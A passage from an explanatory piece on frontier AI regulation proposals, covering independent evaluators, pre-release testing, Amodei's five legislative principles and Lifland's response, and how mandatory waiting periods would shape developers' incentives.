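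The blueprint would also allow standards to tighten but never loosen, and a developer that demonstrated a stronger safeguard could prompt the government to require it of everyone. A company far ahead of its rivals might welcome that, as Whirlpool did with refrigerators, but others might hide what they could achieve.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that Anthropic also proposed a system for rating and assigning evaluators, to stop companies from picking the most lenient ones.

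Even a well-chosen inspector can achieve little if it can't delay a release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework in which CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models, would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a company would gain more from a model that was slow to test than from one that was safe.

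### Amodei's five principles

In November 2026 Amodei proposed five principles for legislation, and Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, responded to them the next day:

1. Companies would assess the risks, including those from poor security, each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test the models.
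3. Every frontier company would have to give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
4. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones.
5. Government and industry would pace the frontier, for example by blocking models whose capabilities had outrun their safety and security.

Lifland supports the first three. He also agrees that the government should be able to block a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public, but he expects disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. Amodei's wording sets no numerical limit. A developer with a safer model would be less likely to face a block, but would not know in advance how safe the model had to be. The decision would depend heavily on whether the developer could persuade officials, although the independent tests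 and embedded evaluators would make it harder to mislead them about the risk.

The waiting period is far easier to enforce, since inspectors only need to know when a model became available and when the company began using it for research. Lifland's group estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic has promised to try a 14-day wait voluntarily. If the company kept it up, the group expects it would delay the automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of office work by about four. These estimates are all very uncertain.

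A fixed wait gives a company no reason to make its models safer, because a safe model has to wait as long as a dangerous one. Amodei would let an agency lengthen the wait substantially. If the agency did so only for models with weak evidence of safety, a developer could avoid the longer wait by producing better evidence. In Gan's race model, a head start of one month improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 8%, so even a modest difference in waiting times would be valuable, and developers would also have a reason to exaggerate their evidence.
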